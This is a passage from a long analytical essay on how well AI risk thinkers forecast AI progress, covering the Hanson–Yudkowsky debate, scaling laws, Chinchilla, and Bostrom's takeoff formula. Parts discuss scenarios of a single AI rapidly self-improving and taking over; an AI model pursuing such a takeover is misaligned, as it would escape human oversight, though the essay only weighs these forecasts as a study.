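Yudkowsky thought the required improvements might be few. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain regions as humans, and a human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, yet chimpanzees do no science. This suggested to him that a small change in design can make an enormous difference. At Jane Street, after looking over what cognitive scientists already understood, he guessed that about ten more major insights were needed.

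Hanson thought that innovation rarely works this way. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart assembled a team to do this, and in 1968 showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could use a head start to get far ahead of everyone else, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people, and that those insights leak from one team to another. He compared a mind to a city, which works well because of a vast number of details, while Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a definite design and function.

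Hanson thought growth could become much faster, with the whole world economy sharing in it. In his view, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how large the undiscovered insights were. For one AI to take over, its next insight would have to make it better at finding further insights than all the other research teams combined, even though those teams were sharing their results. He thought this was possible but unlikely, and that somebody should work on it.

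The Jane Street audience voted 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson wrote that the result was probably weak evidence about him, since contrarians usually win such votes.

### Scoring by surprise

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn searched the book for predictions that could be tested against fifteen years of events. 1a3orn used one long document to avoid picking only the best or worst of each man's statements. 1a3orn thought most readers would accept the first five verdicts below, but that the last two depended on interpretation.

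| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it promising to enter knowledge by hand? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or copies of scanned brains? | AI | Scanned brains, by a little | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
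| Which matters more, algorithms or hardware? | Algorithms | Hardware, along with knowledge | Hanson |
| Can a well-designed AI skip most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Depends on the reading |

The test was to ask whether a follower of Yudkowsky or a follower of Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened. This is sound in principle, because if one person gave an outcome twice the probability that another did, the outcome favors the first by two to one. But the two men rarely gave probabilities, so the reader has to supply them afterwards.

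The score on the first question depends heavily on the probability Hanson would have given. Suppose Yudkowsky gave only a 2% chance that serious AI projects would use a hand-built store of knowledge. They don't use one, which favours Yudkowsky by 0.98 to 0.70, or 1.4 to 1, if Hanson gave 30%, and by 3.3 to 1 if Hanson gave 70%. When Yudkowsky posted a list of Kurzweil's failed predictions during the debate, Hanson replied that a proper score would need a probability for each item and somebody else's forecast of the same things. The debate has forecasts from both men on the same questions, but most of them lack probabilities.

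### Where Yudkowsky did better

The hand-built store of knowledge was Cyc, a project that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Its staff write down everyday facts as logical statements, such as that a man named Bob is an engineer, and a program draws conclusions from them. Cyc now has about 25 million of these statements. Hanson admired Cyc and expected other serious projects to want its knowledge. He agreed with Lenat that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

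Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He proposed testing a system by replacing every English name in it with a random symbol and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well. Cyc might be able to count, but nothing would connect its statements to the world. He wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format. Cyc still has customers, but the leading AI systems don't need it.

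Hanson backed the wrong project and was also wrong about how AI systems would acquire knowledge. He thought people would have to enter knowledge by hand until a system had enough to read and learn for itself. Language models instead learned from ordinary text, without any hand-entered knowledge to start from. This reduces the credit he deserves for stressing the importance of knowledge. One reader of the 2023 scoring thought that Hanson's view, properly understood, implied that deep learning could not work at all.

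Hanson thought that engineers would emulate a human brain, by scanning it and running it as software, slightly sooner than they would write an AI. Since 2008, AI has advanced much further than brain emulation. But both men said they were very unsure about timing, and Hanson only slightly preferred his answer, so 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a small advantage.

### Where the sharing questions get difficult

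Yudkowsky thought the AI programs of 2008 couldn't share what they had learned because they had almost nothing in common. He thought even two AIs with the same design would form their own concepts of an apple, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that most new technologies start with many different designs and then settle on a few. Early inventors tried steam cars and pneumatic mail, for example. He argued that sharing would become easier once AI designs converged.

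The designs converged, mostly on neural networks and largely on the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text, so Hanson was clearly right about the sharing of methods. 1a3orn also sided with Hanson on learned content. Developers routinely take what one network has learned about images or language and build it into another system. They can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their parameters.

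Paul Christiano would credit Yudkowsky with that last item. Christiano wrote that companies mostly train each new model from scratch and throw away a surprising amount. Other readers pointed out that averaging two networks' parameters only works when the networks share a starting point and the early part of their training. If two companies train their models separately, the parameters of one are no use to the other. But developers can pass on knowledge more easily by training one model on answers written by another. Hobbyists were already doing this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. So Yudkowsky was right that separately trained AIs would have trouble exchanging their internal concepts, but this difficulty confined progress to one project much less than he expected.

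### Hardware, algorithms and the desktop from 1996

1a3orn thought the compute question mattered most because it concerned the main trend of the following decade. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec had been roughly right about how fast computers would become, but had probably overestimated how much computing power a mind needs. He suspected that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or even one from 1996. He called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it", but it fitted the rest of his argument, because a team in a basement could build AI only if the hardware there was powerful enough.

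The companies that built modern AI needed far more computing power than that. The processor in a good 2008 desktop could do about 5 × 10¹⁰ floating-point operations per second, and would have needed roughly 190,000 years to train GPT-3, a model well short of human ability. AlexNet succeeded in 2012 with a fairly old kind of network, which its makers could enlarge because they ran it on graphics chips. Between then and 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. These developments would have greatly surprised someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

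Deep learning's progress would have surprised Hanson less than Yudkowsky. In July 2011, a year before AlexNet, Hanson wrote that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources, and only a little from new designs. He wasn't thinking of neural networks, but his short description fits the next ten years very well.

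One objection is that Yudkowsky was talking about running a mind, while most of the compute goes into training one. A trained language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn answered that the models small enough to do so in 2023 were much weaker than the large ones and couldn't keep learning, which a mind presumably must. Small models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody has shown that an undiscovered method couldn't fit a human-level mind into a 2008 desktop. But the claim was wrong about how AI would arrive, which is what mattered for his scenario.

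A more serious objection is that 1a3orn gave algorithms too little credit. One reader imagined sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008. Researchers with the papers could have started at once and bought more machines when they saw the results, while those with only the chips would still have had to invent the transformer and learn how to train very large networks. Later measurements of algorithmic progress support giving algorithms more credit than the 2023 scoring did.

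However, effective compute is the amount of hardware compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so dividing the credit between them is partly artificial. If each improves a thousandfold, the total gain is a millionfold, and removing either improvement would eliminate 99.9% of it. Many of the better algorithms also came from experiments that needed a lot of hardware. Yudkowsky was right that algorithms would keep producing large gains, but wrong to expect that they could do so with hardly any hardware.

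Yudkowsky later partly conceded this, writing that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could produce a general system and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. But he presented this as proof that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he had argued at the time. The simplicity and generality of these systems support that claim, but their improvement with compute does not. He has also suggested that researchers use so much compute because they aren't clever enough to find a better way. This could be true, but no result of the past fifteen years could have counted against it.

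### Human knowledge and big insights

Yudkowsky thought an AI with a good enough design could work out most of what humans know and soon move past it. Hanson thought people were powerful mostly because of what they had accumulated over thousands of years, and that a machine would need to acquire it somehow.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Yudkowsky said this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. 1a3orn contrasted Go with StarCraft II and Dota 2, which are more complicated, and claimed that programs needed human examples to get started in both. That is true of DeepMind's best-known StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program began with random parameters and learned by playing against itself.

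Language models are much better evidence for Hanson, because their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn still left the question open, since it wasn't clear in 2023 whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero would matter more in the end. Christiano would have decided it in Hanson's favor, pointing out that the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't create new knowledge.

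The second half of his remark is out of date. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, and AI has proved theorems that no human had managed to prove. Training still starts with text written by people. Hanson was right that AI would need to start from human knowledge, but Yudkowsky now has a stronger case than he did in 2023 that this need would not limit AI for long.

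The last item shows how people can remember a forecast as better than it was. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky recalled arguing to Hanson that humans can design cars even though they have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", which suggested that one general design could do many jobs. That would have been an impressive argument to make twelve years before GPT-3, but 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky did make a similar claim, that a machine able to do biology research could also learn many other jobs. But that claim is about what the machine could do, and it could be true even if the machine's design were very complicated.

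He also said that few big insights were missing, and readers disagree about whether he was right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in many small ways, which sounds like Hanson's view. A commenter objected that the idea behind the transformer is simple and that most of the difference between the two models was compute. The commenter added that the first system to reach a new level tends to be full of clumsy fixes, and predicted that somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code within two or three years. Open models with fairly plain designs did reach GPT-4's level on common tests in about that time. They could be seen as the product of one insight or of hundreds, depending on what counts as a separate insight.

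### What the tally is worth

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, and thought a reasonable reader could put the result anywhere from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. Hanson leads three to two on the five clearer items, but Christiano's two changes would make it three all, if Christiano accepted the rest. The count is too small and too easily changed to establish that either man is the better forecaster. Some of the items also overlap, since the convergence of AI designs accounts for both sharing questions.

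These smaller questions don't settle the main one. Several large companies built AI in competition with each other and sold it to hundreds of millions of people along the way. In that respect, the path has looked much more like Hanson's than like Yudkowsky's, in which AI stays unimportant until a program in a basement suddenly takes off. But AI has begun to speed up AI research, and one project could still pull far ahead of the others. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky's scenario seemed very likely to fail. Its predictions of little hardware and little warning have already failed, but its prediction of a sudden jump by one AI has not been fully tested.

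It is also unclear whether the AI risk community or mainstream experts should get the credit for Hanson's successes. Neither he nor Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, but Hanson described the importance of hardware quite well in 2011 and did better than Yudkowsky by relying on ordinary economics. He is an economist who argued against Yudkowsky, the community's best-known member. But he also blogged with Yudkowsky, was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, and agreed that AI risk deserved work.

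### New ideas and reliable probabilities

Garfinkel used the debate as one of several examples of overconfidence. He also criticized Yudkowsky for treating the early arguments about danger as nearly decisive, when Garfinkel thought they still had large gaps. He concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk any more than to those of other intelligent people who had thought about it for a long time.

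He called his examples, which were the first that had come to mind, "cherry-picked" in a heading, and said that a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He defended the choice by saying that Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes and that many readers already think very highly of him. In a footnote he added that Hanson had also made a failed prediction by supporting Cyc. After the discussion he conceded that he had not done enough to support his conclusion about deference.

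Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, objected strongly. He argued that people who make no big claims avoid big mistakes, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was much better evidence than anything in the post. But that move shows that Yudkowsky persuaded people, and they could have been persuaded of something false. Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky may be an unusually original thinker, but replied that Ngo had conflated this with whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight.

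Ngo replied that the exact probabilities seldom change a decision. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of something and ought to be 45% sure, a person choosing what to fund would usually make the same choice. Another commenter disagreed, citing work to prevent engineered pandemics. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone must think this work can matter in only one future out of 10,000, while someone who puts the risk at 50% thinks it can matter in half of them. The value they place on the work differs by a factor of 5,000, although both take the danger from AI very seriously.

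Ngo answered that people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give his whole outlook some weight in their decisions, without copying his numbers question by question. He still thought Yudkowsky's general direction deserved more deference than almost anyone else's. Ngo put his own confidence in that outlook at about 15% or 20%.

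## The researchers who bet on scaling, and whether they count as AI risk thinkers

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning. Most of the people who did were building it, and some of them also worried about where it would lead. Whether their foresight counts in favour of the AI risk community depends on what each of them predicted, what evidence they had, and what makes someone a member.

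### Shane Legg's dates

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and then studied neuroscience at University College London. He reviewed his predictions on his blog every year. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, from December 2009, he wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, his most likely year was still about 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

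These dates were early even for an enthusiast. In a survey that same year, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the AI risk community, objected under Legg's post that most people with similar knowledge would disagree, so Legg needed to explain why they were wrong to justify such a narrow range. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but admitted that his sample was probably biased. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The middle of his forecast had hardly moved, but he had become much less sure that AGI would arrive by the late 2030s.

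Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that human-level AI has already arrived. If they are right, Legg's forecast of 2025 is one of the best on record among those that gave a date. Otherwise, he could still prove right, because his range runs to the end of 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. That looks shrewd now, but he could also use it to answer anyone who thinks he was wrong.

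Legg's reasoning was only partly a forecast of scaling. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, which happened in 2022, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer. He thought the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Someone who believed in scaling would have said that fairly simple algorithms already existed and needed to be scaled up a lot.

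His outline of those algorithms was good, however. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models able to do the job of the brain's cortex, and that an AGI would combine them with reinforcement learning. OpenAI released GPT-2, a generative model of text, in February 2019, and developers now routinely train such models further with reinforcement learning. But language models do not use the methods he named as candidates, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis.

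Legg was openly worried about the risks of AI. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to about 50 people in London. On his last slide, Legg imagined many groups working on brain-like AGI in the early 2020s, with the most promising ones getting time on the largest supercomputers, while nobody had a practical theory of how to make the result safe. In the 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He said the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction soon after human-level AI arrived might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

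He had ties to Yudkowsky's institute, whose Canadian branch had given him a $10,000 prize, but he disagreed with its strategy. In a 2009 blog post he wrote that betting everything on one tightly constrained design would almost certainly fail, and that it would be better to fund several promising teams and work on safety alongside them.

### Hassabis and the money behind DeepMind

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had run a video games company. The AI risk community helped them get started. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel funded. Business Insider reports that Thiel put in about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer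 Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky had inspired one of the founders.

The AI risk community's financial role in DeepMind is easy to exaggerate. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and a major donor to work on AI risk, clarified in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which Edge's *Demis Hassabis* describes as Google's largest European acquisition to date.

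Hassabis staked DeepMind on the idea that programs could learn difficult skills on their own, and he picked Go as a target. Gwern recalls in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that before AlphaGo, people thought a program might beat the world champion "in a decade or two". DeepMind did it within months of first beating a professional.

But DeepMind did not bet on scaling the way OpenAI did. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Gwern wrote after GPT-3 came out in 2020, distinguishes a strong form of the idea from a weak one. In the strong form, a developer makes one simple, general kind of network larger, and more sophisticated behaviour follows. In the weak form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the equivalent of a mammal's brain piece by piece, although each piece can then be made larger. Gwern describes the weak form partly in words from Legg's 2009 post.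 So Hassabis was right early about deep learning, but the idea behind GPT-3 belonged to OpenAI, which had less money than DeepMind.

### Sutskever, Amodei and the speech experiments

Ilya Sutskever had seen what a larger network could do when he helped build AlexNet in 2012. The main record of his forecast from around 2015 is a remark that Dario Amodei remembers from their first meeting, shortly before OpenAI began, "The models, they just want to learn." Sutskever meant that a network would keep improving if researchers gave it good data and enough room and otherwise didn't interfere. He later said that the field had already had the ideas but lacked the data, the compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. The remark includes no date or threshold, but Sutskever acted on it by leaving a secure job at Google to co-found OpenAI in December 2015.

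Amodei began by studying the retina, hoping to understand human biology, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's work by about 2005 and thought that AI looked far away. AlexNet changed his mind. He joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, which gave him plenty of data and graphics chips and asked him to help build the best speech recognition system he could. He found that adding layers, training for longer and adding data each helped in a very regular way.

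At first Amodei assumed this was specific to speech. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other areas, including robotics and the video game Dota. Then Alec Radford at OpenAI built GPT-1, released in 2018, which learned to predict text and needed only a little extra training to do other language tasks. This persuaded Amodei that language was the thing to scale.

He wrote up his view in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He lists its contents in a 2026 interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei*. Clever techniques matter very little, and what does matter is:

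- the amount of compute
- the amount of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable

Amodei dates the document to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it 2018. Either date precedes Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which makes much the same argument. The later success of reinforcement learning on language models also fits the document, because he had included goals as well as text prediction.

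Since he didn't publish it, outsiders can't check how confident he was. He now says that in 2019 he gave scaling perhaps a 50% chance of working, and that this was far higher than almost anyone else's estimate. He also admits to mistakes. In 2020 he thought GPT-3 had already learned most of what there was to learn from language, and wondered whether to add reinforcement learning instead of making the model much larger. He had also expected AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability. Instead, models became excellent at some tasks while remaining poor at others.

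Amodei had close ties to the AI risk community by this time. In 2016 he was the lead author of a paper on practical problems in AI safety, written with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its director, Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever had fewer such ties, though OpenAI's founding announcement, which carried his name, warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it badly.

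### A trend that was too steep

In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute*, which measured how fast the compute used in the largest training runs was growing. It had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this rate "astoundingly fast" and looked at what would happen if it continued.

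The trend didn't continue. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). GPT-3 used 3,640. The trend implied growth of more than 500-fold in the two and a half years between them, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute. Researchers later applied the same methods to a larger set of models from 2012 to 2022 and found that compute doubled every 5.7 months. OpenAI had measured a short period that ended with an unusually large project.

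Besides making people expect AI too soon, the error led some to predict that progress would stall. Around 2018 to 2021, they extended the 3.4-month trend and calculated that a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. Since nobody would pay that, they expected growth to stop unless AGI arrived first. The slower trend was affordable for longer, so it could continue.

### The scaling law of 2020

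Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University when he worked with OpenAI on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which quantified the effects of scaling. The team trained many transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, varying the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the network's shape, the length of text it could process at once and the number of examples used for each update to its parameters.

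They measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Size mattered a great deal and shape very little. One network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network. When the model size suits the budget and there is enough data, the loss follows

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. With one petaflop/s-day the formula gives a loss of 2.66, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct token. With a thousand times as much compute the loss is 1.88 and the probability is about 15%. The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

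Kaplan and colleagues predicted that larger language models would continue to perform better, and GPT-3 confirmed this a few months later. But they wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks, and that a smooth loss curve could hide sudden changes in ability. Amodei similarly said in 2023 that the loss is very predictable, but the moment when a model learns arithmetic or programming is not.

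They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. For a hundred times the compute, they recommended a model about 29 times larger, trained on only about 3.5 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to clash with their finding that loss falls faster with more data than with more parameters. Their answer was that large models learn more from each token, so the most efficient use of compute is to train a very large model and stop long before it has finished improving.

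They noticed that this advice led to a contradiction. If data grew so slowly, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than a model could reach with that much text. They estimated that the two predictions would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best possible performance there. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 23 times the compute at the crossing point, and language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4. The conjecture was too pessimistic, partly because the advice about data was wrong.

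### The correction of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, returned to the question of how to divide a fixed budget between model size and data. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the third is the penalty for having too little training. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which was that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, each should grow about tenfold.

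They traced the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it during a run, so the last steps are small. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. They could estimate the result of a short run from the loss partway through a long one, but at that point the model had not yet taken its small final steps. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, which helped make it seem that the best model size grows faster than the best amount of data. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

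Hoffmann and colleagues tested their answer by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters varies. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work, cites a later result that developers need fewer tokens per parameter when the text is higher quality.

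The people at OpenAI were right that more compute would keep improving models, but for two years they and others used it inefficiently. DeepMind, which Gwern had described in 2020 as not believing in scaling the way OpenAI did, corrected the mistake. The correction also meant that a given amount of compute could produce a more capable model than OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper implied.

### What Gwern predicted and when

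In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern, who is often remembered as an early prophet of scaling, describes being "highly skeptical" of its advocates from 2004 onwards and concludes, "I was wrong and they were right." Even in early 2020, Gwern had expected the gains to start fading before models reached 100 billion parameters, but they had not faded in GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Gwern also reports knowing of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear at this size.

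Gwern deserves credit mainly for recognizing GPT-3's significance when, according to the essay, most researchers ignored or mocked it. Gwern correctly argued that governments and big companies could easily afford to make models far larger, but wrongly thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. One began within three years, after ChatGPT. Gwern was a prolific contributor to LessWrong and had a reputation at stake, but no laboratory or investment.

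In the earlier draft on why deep learning was a surprise, Gwern suspects that there was no graph in the 1990s that a reasonable person should have believed. General methods that excel with huge amounts of compute do worst with small amounts, where researchers can get better results by building in their own knowledge. The general methods then lose funding, which leaves them with even fewer results. This partly defends the mainstream experts who ignored neural networks, since they were following the results they had. It also means that people like Moravec, who expected computing power to settle the matter, had little proof to offer.

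### Three definitions of membership

A person could belong to the AI risk community in at least three senses, each judged at the time of the forecast:

1. *Concern*: the person had publicly treated catastrophic risk from AI as a serious problem.
2. *Ties*: the person worked with, took money from or regularly took part in the network around MIRI, LessWrong and effective altruism.
3. *Reliance*: the person reached the forecast by way of the community's own arguments.

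| Person | Forecast or bet | Concern | Ties | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AGI around 2025 (2009) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hassabis | Learning programs would master Go (2010 to 2016) | Partly | Yes | No |
| Sutskever | Large networks would keep learning (2015) | Partly | Few | No |
| Amodei | "Big Blob of Compute" (2017 or 2018) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kaplan | Loss would keep falling predictably (2020) | Little on record | Some | No |
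| Gwern | Scaling would continue after GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Hassabis gets "partly" for concern because he asked for an ethics board when he sold DeepMind to Google, but had said less in public before then. Kaplan gets "some" for ties because he was working with Amodei and his paper thanks Christiano and Ajeya Cotra (then at Open Philanthropy), among others, for discussions and comments on drafts. Gwern's essay draws mainly on laboratory results but also cites a LessWrong essay that describes the brain as a general learning machine.

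The AI risk community can claim three of the six researchers if the test is concern about AI risk, or five with the partial cases. It can claim four if the test is ties to the community, or five with Kaplan. It can claim none outright if the test is reliance on the community's thinking. People who say the community foresaw scaling are usually counting by concern or ties, but reliance matters most to the argument that the community's way of thinking produces good forecasts.

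### Who deserves the credit

Legg and Amodei are the best examples in the community's favor. Both wrote about safety before most of their colleagues took it seriously, and both were willing to think about general intelligence when many researchers found the subject embarrassing. Legg said in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew left the term out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. Many people in speech recognition must have noticed that larger networks did better, but few concluded that the same would be true of everything else. Someone who already thought AGI was possible and important had more reason to draw that conclusion.

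Amodei's own account only weakly supports this. He had read Yudkowsky about a decade before he believed in scaling, and came away thinking that AI was far off. A series of experiments changed his mind. When Patel asked why he had generalized from speech when others hadn't, he said he didn't know and that it might have been random. He also gave the more ordinary reason that Baidu had asked him for the best possible system, whereas a young academic needs an idea that looks clever and new, and "make it bigger" doesn't.

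Yudkowsky doesn't claim these predictions for himself either. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, he credited other people with bold, correct predictions about AI. He named Hassabis, for expecting deep learning to work and then conquering Go, and Amodei, for expecting that stacking more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out. One critic replied that such predictions were too vague to make up a track record and that only scored probabilities should count. A defender of Yudkowsky complained that the same critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's failures, which was no more rigorous. The defender had a point, because requiring scored probabilities would exclude most of the failures on Garfinkel's list as well as Amodei's success.

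People with no known attachment to the AI risk community also did much of the work that scaling depended on. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, and Radford built GPT-1. Kaplan and colleagues name a 2017 Baidu study by Hestness and colleagues as one of the closest forerunners of their own work. Ng ran the group where Amodei first saw the scaling pattern, but did not share Amodei's worries about catastrophe. Without the people who were concerned about AI risk, deep learning would probably still have scaled, though perhaps a few years later.

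The community has a stronger claim to influence, since it helped DeepMind find its first major investor and its worries were part of the reason OpenAI was founded. But that influence is weak evidence of how well its members forecast.

The six names also come from a list that people drew up after scaling had succeeded. To compare the two groups, we would need to know how many people in each had the chance to foresee it and didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 out of 300 people in the community foresaw scaling, and 6 out of 10,000 mainstream AI researchers did. Most of those who foresaw it would be outsiders, but a member of the community would have been about 17 times as likely to foresee it, and 99% of members would still have missed it. Christiano argued in 2016 that existing methods might be enough for AGI, but Yudkowsky had expected new insights to be needed, and Gwern was unconvinced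 until 2020. Someone who decided in 2015 to trust the community as a whole would have had no obvious way to know that they should listen to Amodei in particular.

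## Bostrom, MIRI and Christiano on what form advanced AI would take

Apart from the few who bet on scaling, the AI risk community's best-known writers of the 2010s focused more on what advanced AI would be like than on when it would arrive. Their texts only partly support the now common verdict that they correctly expected AI to come quickly but wrongly expected a single-minded optimizer instead of a chatbot trained on internet text. The community's most famous book did not forecast quick progress, and several members who disagreed with their colleagues described the form of current AI fairly well.

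### Timing and takeoff in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom writes in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be close or its date to be predictable, though he calls one "somewhat likely" this century. This is vaguer than his 1998 paper, which argued for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. The book also reports surveys of AI experts, which Hogarth's *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* summarizes as giving a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Hogarth suspected that these experts were on the optimistic side, as did Bostrom, who wrote that they had given too little probability to late dates.

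Bostrom's one short-range forecast also underestimated the pace of progress. Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and he wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol twenty months after *Superintelligence* came out.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described five routes to superintelligence: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. He thought AI would probably get there first. He treated neural networks as one of several techniques that roughly approximate an ideal reasoner, which draws exactly the right conclusions from its evidence. He correctly said that the ability to learn would have to be part of the core design, not added later. But he did not single out large networks as the likely method, or text as their training data.

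He was most specific about takeoff, which he described with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is. If recalcitrance stays constant, a fixed team of people improves the system by the same amount each month. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If its capability doubles in the first year, it will be eight times as capable after three. If improvements also get easier to find, it will grow faster still.

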